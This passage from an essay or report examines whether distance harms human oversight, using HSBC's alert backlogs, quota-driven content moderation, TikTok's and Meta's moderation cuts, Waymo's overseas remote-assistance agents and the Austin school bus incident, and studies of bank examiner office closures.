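The Indian moderator who never recommended de-ranking worked for an Indian platform, so distance from a foreign headquarters can't explain the habit, but lack of time can. Perhaps offshored oversight fails because companies buy it cheaply and run it on quotas, and distance matters little. If so, reviewers at home should make similar mistakes under the same pressure, and reviewers abroad should do well if they have enough time. HSBC's US bank offers a partial test because it had people in both India and Delaware reviewing money-laundering alerts.

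### HSBC's 17,000 alerts

In its July 2012 report *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how senior people at the bank had heard about the shortage of compliance staff years before. In October 2007 Carolyn Wind, the US bank's head of compliance, raised it with the board's audit committee. About a month later, the bank told her she was losing her job. She said a superior told her that the board had lost confidence in her, which she connected with her comments to the committee. Wind had raised the shortage with no offshore office or vendor between her and the board. Anyone in compliance who heard what happened to her had a good reason not to ask for more staff.

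In 2008 a manager wrote that the bank could hire first-level staff, who are the first to examine each alert, only offshore. Without more reviewers in India, the bank might therefore have added none at all, and the queue would have grown.

Cheaper labor can allow more time for each review, depending on how the employer uses the savings. Suppose a bank has $1 million a year to review 100,000 alerts, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year and costs $100,000 in New York or $25,000 in Bengaluru. The budget covers just under 10 minutes per alert in New York and about 38 minutes in Bengaluru. With the work in Bengaluru, the bank could use the extra time to investigate more carefully, or it could hire only ten people, keep reviews at just under 10 minutes and save $750,000, and the distance from headquarters would be the same.

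HSBC's US bank had a procedure for notifying managers when reviewers fell behind. It notified one level of management when 3% of alerts were overdue, and progressively higher levels at 4% and 6%. The procedure didn't depend on anyone being willing to report bad news, so it avoided one of the usual reasons that warnings fail to reach managers. Overdue alerts still stayed high for months. The notices didn't give reviewers more time, so managers would have had to find more staff or accept the delay.

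The percentage also measured only lateness, so a team could lower it by hiring people or by examining each alert less carefully.

In early 2010 the OCC's examiners found more than 17,000 alerts that nobody had reviewed, and the bank had to clear them by June. If it had 100 working days, it needed to close about 170 old alerts a day on top of the new ones. It met the deadline with reviewers in India, staff in Delaware, temporary volunteers and outside contractors. An independent assessment then found that 34% of the alerts had to be redone, which would be nearly 5,800 alerts if that share held for the whole backlog.

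Rushing may not even have saved time. If it cut the work on each alert by a quarter, redoing 34% of the alerts at the proper pace would have made the whole job about 9% longer than doing it carefully once.

The Hindu opened its report on the Senate's findings with HSBC's staff in India, who had "come under the scanner" for deficiencies in their work. Further down, it noted that the alerts in question had been closed by Indian reviewers "and others". The Senate report doesn't divide the 34% error rate by site, so it barely narrows the range of possible error rates for the Indian team. If that team closed half of the alerts, for example, it could have mishandled anywhere from none to 68% of its share.

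Some separate evidence suggests that the work in India may have had problems well before the rush. The OCC visited in 2007 and noted "Weak Monitoring Procedures" in the bank's internal controls, as The Hindu also reported. But this was a criticism of the bank's monitoring, and it doesn't allow a comparison with Delaware.

### The same pressure in Delaware

HSBC's office in New Castle, Delaware, is about two hours by road from New York. Reuters interviewed former employees of the office for a 2012 investigation, which the Bangladeshi site BankInfoBD reprinted as *HSBC’s money-laundering crackdown riddled with lapses*. Everett Stern, one of those employees, joined in October 2010. He said there were several backlogs and that the aim was to close as many alerts as possible. Within months the bank made him a specialist in Middle Eastern transactions, although he told Reuters he was no expert.

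A separate group of contractors, many of them former law-enforcement officials, was re-examining old transactions on the OCC's orders. One said that investigators who couldn't find information about a party to a payment had to close the case even if it looked suspicious. Another said that supervisors "wanted quantity, not quality". These contractors presumably had investigative skills that a low-cost office might lack, but they described the same pressure to close cases.

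American Banker's *HSBC Whistle-Blower Presses for New Laundering Probe* reports that one manager sent an email praising the Delaware staff for clearing so many alerts and listing the people who had closed the most in the past week. A reviewer who spent two days uncovering a shell company would rank near the bottom by that measure. Stern also alleged that the bank rehired hundreds of debt collectors from its former credit card business as anti-laundering officers, although they had no compliance experience.

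HSBC told Reuters that the quality of the Delaware work met its high expectations and that senior managers and quality-assurance teams reviewed it regularly. Stern had settled a dispute with the bank over alleged retaliation and was campaigning for a new investigation, and the contractors were anonymous. Their accounts are good evidence that an onshore office can push reviewers to close alerts too fast. But nobody published an error rate for Delaware, and the accounts aren't enough to establish that it made as many mistakes as India.

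The complaints continued after HSBC's $1.9 billion settlement with US authorities in December 2012. In ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, an investigation with BuzzFeed News, more than a dozen former compliance officers said the bank gave them too little time to investigate properly and little power to close problem accounts. They also said branches outside the United States often ignored their requests for customer information. Distance may well have contributed to that last problem, but here the reviewers were seeking information from the distant offices.

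### Nineteen seconds per item

Content moderation shows more precisely how quotas change reviewers' work. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they reach decisions. Moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item without breaks, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which describes the research. In that time, they had to apply a long, confidential and often changing set of rules to a post that might come from the United States, South America, Europe or the Middle East.

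Tania Chatterjee, who led the study, used screen-sharing to watch some moderators work. They chose the items they could judge quickly and left the complicated ones outstanding. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and de-ranking it took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. If each step takes three seconds, de-ranking takes six seconds longer, which is almost a third of the time available. Moderators also relied on tools that flag words or phrases, because that was faster than judging the post themselves. As a result, they left harmful posts up and removed innocent ones.

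An accuracy target doesn't necessarily prevent this. The 95% these moderators had to reach allows 75 mistakes in a shift of 1,500 items. If one item in twenty is difficult, a moderator who gets all the easy ones right can get every difficult one wrong and still meet the target. Someone checking an AI system's outputs against the same target could miss nearly all of its unusual faults and still score well, because most outputs are fine. A company would have to measure accuracy on the difficult items separately to notice the problem.

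Workers commonly face both speed and accuracy targets. Ahmad found this combination in her earlier fieldwork in India. According to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, workers in Colombia and Kenya said they had 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases per shift. These figures fit together poorly, since even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and twenty minutes. The workers may have meant the time they had for simple cases, or they may have spent much of the shift on other things.

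A 2026 report by the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organization, and GIZ, Germany's development agency, examines how companies manage such workers through software. It draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group discussions. Some systems make workers finish one task before seeing the next. This would stop the moderators in Chatterjee's study from picking the easy items, but they could still rush the difficult ones. The software can also measure speed and accuracy, and poor figures can lead to a warning or removal from the job.

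The same report describes a firm where a worker under strain could ask a supervisor for a lighter load. Where software has replaced the supervisor, workers find it harder to raise any problem with the work. If the software also treats time spent describing a new fault as idle time, a reviewer has another reason not to report the fault.

Chatterjee's study is small, and it doesn't report how often the moderators were wrong or compare them with moderators at a headquarters. But the shortcuts follow so directly from the targets and the number of clicks that people in California would probably behave much the same under the same conditions. Some of the remedies are also cheap. A platform could make de-ranking as quick as removal without relocating moderators or raising their pay.

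### Contracts that discourage questions

A moderator could tell her employer that 19 seconds isn't enough, but her contract may give her little support. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) studied four cases from outsourcing companies in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers used the EU's data protection law, which lets people request the personal data an organization holds about them, to obtain contracts and non-disclosure agreements that their employers had never given them. The law can apply to workers in Africa if their data passes through Europe.

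The workers had no clear description of their tasks, in their employment contracts or elsewhere. They had also signed very restrictive non-disclosure agreements without receiving a copy. A reviewer without a copy can't check whether she may tell the client, a regulator or a researcher about a dangerous flaw, so her safest course is to tell nobody.

Five of the paper's seven authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, and several have been in conflict with former employers, which could bias the paper. Documents are less open to this bias than recollections, but four cases are too few to show what is typical.

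The same research group surveyed 81 African data workers, a category that includes moderators and people who label data for AI training. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports short-term contracts, wages below national averages and routine overwork across companies and countries. The researchers designed the questionnaire with the union to serve the union's organizing goals, so the answers may overrepresent dissatisfied workers.

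Offshoring may itself help to keep conditions poor. Mark Graham, who directs the labor research project Fairwork, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that moderation jobs are easy to move between places, which creates "a race to the bottom for wages, working conditions, protections". A vendor in Nairobi that asks for 40 seconds per item could lose work to a rival in Manila that will accept 20. The price is then low partly because the work can easily move, and a fair comparison between offices has to take this into account. A company's own capability center faces less of this pressure, because moving it means replacing the company's own staff and managers.

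Working conditions can improve or worsen in the same place. Tighanimine and colleagues describe Fairwork's assessments of Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Africa. Sama initially met none of Fairwork's standards. After discussions with Fairwork, it made 24 changes to its policies and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, then fell to 3 in the next assessment. Sama's distance from its clients can't explain either the rise or the fall. Pidoux and colleagues cite research in which conditions at outsourcing companies improved when clients demanded it.

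Fairwork measures how companies treat workers, not how well the workers review. A good employer could still give its reviewers bad rules or ignore what they report.

### TikTok's fewer, larger hubs

In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of jobs from its trust and safety team in London. According to The Independent's *TikTok accused of ‘sacrificing online safety’ amid AI-driven job cuts*, more than 400 people were at risk, and TikTok intended to move work to other European offices and outside providers. Sky News, in a story carried by Radio Royal, understood that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the moderators.

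In the open letter *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*, Britain's federation of unions, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), accused TikTok of replacing skilled British workers with unproven AI and with people in places like Kenya or the Philippines who worked in "gruelling conditions" for "poverty pay". Any of these might make moderation worse, but the remedies differ. Better pay and more time would help with the conditions, for example, but wouldn't make the AI more accurate.

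Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the complaint in October. According to The Independent, it said that relying more on AI "directly contradicts" TikTok's position six months earlier, when the company called human moderators central to its process. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether TikTok had assessed the risk to users and whether outside providers would take over the work.

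TikTok replied on November 7 that its evidence showed the changes would improve the "efficacy of moderation". MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025) reported that the company shared neither its data nor its risk assessment. Onwurah said the company had "come up empty" when asked to show that the shift wouldn't expose users to more harm, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). A parliamentary committee can't stop the redundancies, though it can embarrass a company with public criticism like this.

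TikTok later told the committee that it removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 153 million a year earlier, and that the share it removed before anyone watched them rose from 80.1% to 93%. The number of videos that people saw before removal therefore fell from about 30 million to about 12 million, a large improvement if the removals were correct.

These figures cover only videos that TikTok removed. They exclude harmful videos that both the software and the moderators missed, and they count harmless videos removed by mistake as successes. The quarter also came too soon after the announcement to show much about the effect of losing the London team. TikTok could measure that effect by having independent reviewers check a random sample of all British videos before and after the change, including the ones it left up.

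TikTok's head of trust and safety works in San Jose, California, and reports to the chief executive. The moderators in London were more than 8,000 kilometers and eight time zones from him. Moving their work to Lisbon would barely change that distance, though it might take the work further from people who know British slang and politics. Giving the work to an agency in any location would add a contract between the moderators and the company.

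TikTok made further cuts in July 2026. A spokesperson said the company was "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs" and didn't attribute the cuts to AI (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). The newspaper also cited reports of layoffs in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. In Dublin, TikTok planned to create 320 posts but end up with about 300 fewer workers overall (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). It also decided to close its Nashville office, cutting 250 jobs and affecting moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). The cuts don't look like a simple move from expensive countries to cheaper ones, since Malaysia reportedly lost staff too.

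TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). That could still leave as many as 5.6 million removals that did not come from automated detection. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithm lets through.

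### Meta's move from vendors to AI

Meta announced on March 19, 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, while strengthening its "internal systems and workforce", according to RTÉ. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) noted that its vendors include Accenture. Meta had been testing the systems since at least the previous year and described the start of their deployment in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

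Meta's stated reason was quality. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), the company said that its new systems, built on large language models, "consistently perform better" than its existing methods and were better at spotting scams, celebrity impersonators and adult sexual solicitation. Meta had told its Oversight Board that ordinary reviewers couldn't apply the rule on fake celebrities consistently. Software might apply it more consistently than thousands of people with 19 seconds each, but that wouldn't show that it would do better than people who had enough time.

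If Meta keeps more of the remaining human work inside the company, some barriers between reviewers and decision makers should disappear. For example, a reviewer wouldn't need a vendor's account manager to pass on her warning. But there would be fewer reviewers to notice a new problem, and they would depend more on the AI to select what they see.

Their work would also get harder. Suppose that out of 100 items, 90 are easy and take 10 seconds each, while 10 are difficult and take 100 seconds each. The average is 19 seconds, so a quota of 1,500 items just fits into an eight-hour shift. If AI then handles 80% of the easy items, 18 easy and 10 difficult ones remain, and the average rises to 42 seconds. A reasonable quota would then be about 680 items. The same applies to a capability center that follows EY's advice to let AI agents do the routine work and leave the exceptions to staff. A manager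 who sees the lower output but doesn't know how the mix has changed could easily conclude that the reviewers have become lazy.

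## Remote assistance to driverless cars from the Philippines

Driverless cars already divide work between software and people in this way. The software does nearly all the driving, and people help when a situation is unclear. The industry calls this remote assistance, meaning human advice sent to an automated vehicle in response to its request for help. For example, a driverless truck might request advice about an unusual road closure, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter from a company that runs such trucks.

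Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, gets some of this advice from the Philippines. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). This is the clearest public case of people abroad assisting an AI system while it runs, because Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the company to explain the arrangement in writing.

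### How a car asks for help

Waymo's letter to Markey describes roughly these steps:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. Agents don't watch the cars and wait for trouble.
2. The request goes to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the situation and answers. The simplest tasks are checking whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. A harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle.
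4. The software stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it settles the question before the agent answers.
5. If advice does arrive, the software checks it against the car's current surroundings and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds off on a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

Waymo's letter gives little detail about what is on the agent's screen. Zoox's letter gives more detail about Zoox's own tool, which shows an agent what the car's system detects, including sounds, and the system's planned actions.

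Waymo reserves the most serious work for its Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. Only this team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They would move it at 2 miles per hour from a fast lane to the shoulder, and as of February Waymo had never done this outside training. Waymo describes the team as its most senior and experienced agents, but an agent in the Philippines would have to move to the United States to join it. At HSBC, by contrast, a validator's formal authority depends on their job rather than the city they work in.

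Waymo supervises its overseas agents partly through vendors. It judges all agents on correctness and handling time, much as social media companies judge moderators. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live work. This should keep careless agents off live work, but it also gives agents a reason not to report their own mistakes.

### What the senator found

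Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies on February 3, 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Markey's office published its findings on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

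Waymo was the only one of the seven to use agents abroad. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents work in two Philippine cities. The agents there must hold a Philippine driving license, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo trains them in local US road rules but doesn't require a US license. Markey's report calls this an "unprecedented safety risk" because the rules of the road differ between countries.

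A US license would show that an agent had learned to drive among American signs, signals and school buses. It wouldn't show much about how well the agent knows the place where the car is, since an agent in Michigan could advise a car in Texas without having taken a Texas driving test. Every agent needs some training in local rules, and a test on those rules would be better evidence than the license.

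None of the seven companies would disclose how often its agents intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it wasn't relevant to judging the software. Markey wanted it because frequent help would undermine the claim that the cars are autonomous. People outside Waymo also need the figure to judge whether distance matters, because they can't calculate how often agents in either country make mistakes without knowing how many requests those agents answer.

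The staffing figures give little indication of how often Waymo's cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 an hour. Waymo gives about 2,400 rides an hour on average, so its agents could be answering anywhere from almost no requests to three or four per ride.

The companies were somewhat more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and its agent:

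| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds | Where the agents work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 (worst case 500) | United States |
| Waymo, domestic agents | 150 | United States |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 | Philippines |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | United States |
| Zoox | 333 in the worst case | United States |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given | United States |

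Waymo's signals take two-thirds longer to reach the Philippines than to reach its US centers. Motional's signals take even longer, although all its agents are in the United States, so distance is only one of the things that determine latency.

### An extra tenth of a second

Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than "network distance", and that its two US centers have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey replies in his report that Waymo's own overseas figure undermines this argument. Both have a point. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometers between California and the Philippines. That is over half of the extra 100 milliseconds of overseas latency, and no improvement to the network can remove it.

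A car moving at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second) travels about 1.3 meters during an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, or about 2.7 meters if there is the same delay in each direction. That distance could matter a great deal if the agent were steering around a pedestrian, but a car that has stopped to wait for an answer doesn't move during the delay.

The agent's response takes much longer than transmission. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer, including transmission, at "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds with a US agent, it would be about 5.2 with an equally quick agent in the Philippines. An agent in Michigan who hesitated for one extra second would add five times as much delay as moving the work to the Philippines does. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 67 meters in five seconds, so Waymo's software handles braking and collision avoidance without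 waiting for anyone.

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but according to the report, nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. The research is more relevant to Tesla, whose agents can take direct control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla's agents all work in Texas and California, and the company didn't give Markey a latency figure.

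Markey also asked for worst-case latency, but Waymo's letter gives only the median for each group. The 100-millisecond difference between the medians doesn't show whether connections to the Philippines freeze more often than domestic ones, which would force cars to pull over more often. Waymo says that its cars can find a safe place to stop without help and that other centers take over if one fails.

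### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a Waymo agent happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation.

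An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before an agent answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

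Markey's report says the incident raises serious questions about whether the agent held a US driver's license and whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The report cites the NTSB's account, which places the agent in Novi, Michigan, but doesn't mention that location.

Because the agent was in the US, the incident loses most of the support it seemed to give Markey's case against overseas agents. The license policy he criticizes applies to agents in the Philippines, so this agent presumably had a US license. Waymo's median latency is also lower for its US centers than for its overseas ones. This connection could have been unusually slow, but the car was standing still and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so a short delay is unlikely to explain the agent's answer. Knowledge of Texas law wasn't the obvious problem either, since the agent only had to report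 what was visible.

Markey's other argument from the incident is stronger. All seven companies had assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but here the software had correctly stopped the car and then moved it after a human gave a wrong answer. Waymo's software can reject advice, but it had sent this question because its own assessment was uncertain, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent had no formal control of the car but seems to have had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over whether it moved. An agent in the Philippines who received the same prompt would have had the same authority.

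It would be equally wrong to conclude from the Austin incident that agents in Michigan are worse. Even if agents in the Philippines made twice as many mistakes as those in the United States on the same number of questions about school buses, any given mistake would still have a one-in-three chance of coming from the United States. The incident also doesn't show how often agents stop a car from making a mistake.

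When the NTSB published its account in March, its investigation was still open and it had not yet determined a probable cause for even this one mistake. Two days later, School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), a headline that overstates what the NTSB had found. The article reports that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in Austin that school year. The school district had recorded thousands of such violations, and officials said human drivers committed the vast majority.

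The car's software may be a bigger problem than its remote agents. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update software that could let them pass a stopped school bus. On November 9, 2026, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, while Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

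Waymo could find out whether location affects its agents' accuracy, because it logs every interaction and sends requests to a common pool of agents. If each question goes to whichever certified agent is free, chance largely determines which country answers it. Waymo could then compare the error rates of US and Philippine agents on questions from the same hours of the day. With about 7,700 answers from each country, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 1% and 1.5%. The comparison would not separate the effect of distance from the effect of using vendors, unless Waymo's US agents also work for vendors.

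### Is the agent driving?

Waymo says in its defense that its agents advise and never drive. It says the software makes every real-time driving decision, so a late or mistaken answer from an agent shouldn't cause a collision. TÜV SÜD, a company that tests and certifies products, audited the program in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centers, which isn't identified in the letter. The audit covered training, procedures and cybersecurity, and Waymo's summary of it doesn't include an error rate for agents.

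Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks this defense avoids the issue. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, posted the day after the Senate hearing, he accepts that the agents don't steer. But he argues that someone who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and says an earlier Waymo mishap involved that. Waymo had described the agent's advice as "just one additional input" to the software. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer.

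He suggests that a Waymo car may briefly drop from Level 4 to Level 2 automation when it requests help. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits without needing a human to take over, while a Level 2 car needs constant human supervision. The comparison is imperfect, because a Level 2 driver has to notice danger unprompted, while a Waymo agent sees nothing until a request arrives. But the Austin incident, which the NTSB described a month after his post, fits his main point well, because the car relied on an agent for one fact and broke the law when the agent got it wrong.

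If Koopman is right, a national border matters for legal reasons, apart from any effect on latency. States license drivers and can punish them, but Texas would presumably find it much harder to hold an agent in the Philippines responsible for a traffic offense than one in Michigan. Koopman adds that a car can't be legally responsible for anything, so Waymo's statement that the car is responsible for its own driving leaves open which person or company is responsible.

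Koopman thinks the real question is whether the car and its agents are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record is relevant because it reflects any advice the agents gave. The company says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence about the car and agents combined, but it doesn't separate US agents from overseas ones, and it leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody, like the one in Austin.

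### Bills that separate drivers from assistants

Members of Congress from both parties objected to Waymo's overseas agents. In February, the Republican congressman Buddy Carter wrote to the Transportation Department asking it to investigate the use of agents abroad (Carter, 2026). When the Democratic senator Edward J. Markey published his findings, he asked NHTSA to do the same and promised a bill on agents' location, latency and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). By July the federal government was working on safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

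The BUILD America 250 Act, a House bill, would require everyone who remotely assists, dispatches or drives a driverless commercial vehicle to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The bill left committee with support from both parties, as the Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act* noted. Its automation rules mainly cover trucks. Aurora, the trucking company among the seven companies Markey questioned, already keeps all its agents in the United States.

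California went further and passed a law, but only after narrowing the bill. An earlier version required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a California license, according to a June analysis by the California State Assembly. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called the license rule an "arbitrary geography-based restriction". The think tank also objected to a proposed minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty, rather than 70, for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

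Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to the official digest, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the location and license rules apply only to remote drivers. The digest doesn't mention a minimum ratio. The location rule therefore probably doesn't cover Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who can keep advising cars in California if they count as assistants, as the company maintains. Yet the legislature wrote in the law's findings that anyone "providing remote input" to a moving vehicle must be in the United States because of latency, and that reason also applies to them.

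A Washington, DC, bill revised in November deals with remote operators' working conditions instead. It would let the city limit their hours, set how many cars each one may handle and require a driver's license, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

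## Studies that isolate the effect of distance

Case histories can't establish that distance does harm, which is the assumption made by lawmakers who want remote workers kept in the country. HSBC's reviewers in India and its staff in Delaware worked under much the same pressure, and the agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin was in Michigan rather than abroad. A convincing test has to compare work done at different distances under otherwise similar conditions.

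Companies rarely move people at random. Most researchers therefore wait for an outside event, such as a new flight route or an office closure, and use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares two changes over the same period:

effect of distance = change where distance changed − change where distance stayed the same

Suppose a regulator closes its office in a town, and risky loans at the banks it supervised rise from 10% to 14% of their lending. If risky loans rise from 10% to 13% at the town's other banks, the local economy probably accounts for three of the four percentage points and the closure for the other one. The method fails if risky lending would have changed by different amounts in the two groups even without the closure, so researchers spend much of their effort ruling that out.

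### Bank examiners with a longer drive

The OCC has its headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices around the country. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what banks did after their field office closed. They traced the offices from 1984 to 2014 through old internal telephone directories, as they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). The OCC usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business and could take over the small office's banks, so a closure wasn't simply a sign that those banks were in trouble.

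The ratio of capital (which absorbs losses) to assets fell by 3.7% at the affected banks, compared with other banks in the same metropolitan area. A bank with $8.00 of capital for every $100 of assets would drop to about $7.70. The banks chose to do this by paying 10% more in dividends than similar banks. They also failed more often two to three years later. In the strictest comparison, the increase was small, about one extra failure a year per 800 affected banks, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

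In slides from 2017, Gopalan and colleagues report that state-chartered banks, which the OCC doesn't supervise, showed no change when a nearby OCC office closed. A local slump is therefore an unlikely explanation for the cuts in capital that other banks made after a closure. They also report that when the OCC opened an office, banks near it raised their capital by about the same amount.

This is surprising because the OCC's headquarters could see every bank's capital ratio in regular reports throughout. But local examiners often require more capital than the legal minimum, and they learn things on visits that aren't in the reports. A company that supervises a distant AI system from a dashboard could have the same problem if it sees the correct figures but has nobody close enough to the system to question them.

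When an office closes, the drive to a bank gets longer and the bank also gets new examiners. Gopalan and colleagues doubt that broken relationships explain the result, because banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted less. Their evidence on distance itself is mixed. Across all banks, a larger increase in driving time made no statistically significant difference to the fall in capital, but it did in one small group of banks separated out by size.

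*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) provides stronger evidence on this point. It studies office closures by three federal regulators from 2002 to 2013 and covers only community banks, whose examiners travel to them. Banks in the same county often have different regulators, so each closure affected some banks but not others nearby. The affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10%, mostly in riskier types of loan, and those whose new supervising office was farther away took more risk. Banks whose regulator's office closed before the 2008–09 financial crisis had more bad loans during it and were more likely to fail.

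Being close can also bias supervisors in a bank's favor. Lim and colleagues cite research in which state regulators were more lenient than federal ones toward the same banks, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. But banks became riskier when their examiners moved away, so on average the better information that nearby examiners had outweighed any favoritism.

Lim and colleagues also describe a case that could easily be mistaken for an effect of distance. In 1983 a regulator of savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and the savings banks it supervised became riskier. Most of its examiners had quit rather than move. A company that sends its oversight work to another country usually replaces the reviewers too, and the loss of experience could weaken oversight regardless of where the new reviewers work.

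### Headquarters a flight away

In *When the Boss Comes to Town* (2020), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether a company's facilities break fewer rules when managers from headquarters can visit more easily. They couldn't track visits directly, so they used flight times as a proxy. In 2006, for example, US Airways introduced a direct flight between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, that was two hours faster than the route through Denver. A Philadelphia company with a plant in Portland could then visit it more easily. The researchers compared such plants with the same company's plants elsewhere, to account for company-wide changes, and with Portland plants run from other cities, to account for local changes. They summarize the study in *Corporate misconduct and manager visits*, published in Strategic Finance.

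The 1,165 companies in the study had 21,268 recorded violations between 2000 and 2017, nearly three-quarters of them about workplace safety or health. When the flight became at least two hours shorter each way, penalties fell by 23.4%.

That is a large effect for a change in airline timetables, but nobody observed the visits. The records also include only violations that a federal agency caught, so a plant that got better at hiding them would appear to have improved. The comparisons also can't fully rule out that an airline started a route because a company was already expanding at both ends of it.

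Visits may also improve work by motivating staff. *Manager visits heighten workers' motivation, productivity* (2024) describes a Cornell-led study of a Latin American bank, where sales rose in the days before a division manager's visit and in the weeks after it. The researchers attribute this to motivation more than to the feeling of being watched. If they are right, an executive's visit to reviewers in Manila may lead to better reports even if the executive inspects nothing.

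### Software teams in separate buildings

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) studied software engineers at a large US online retailer. Other engineers had to review each program before it went live, so the study measures a kind of checking. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, but only the teams that had sat together lost that closeness.

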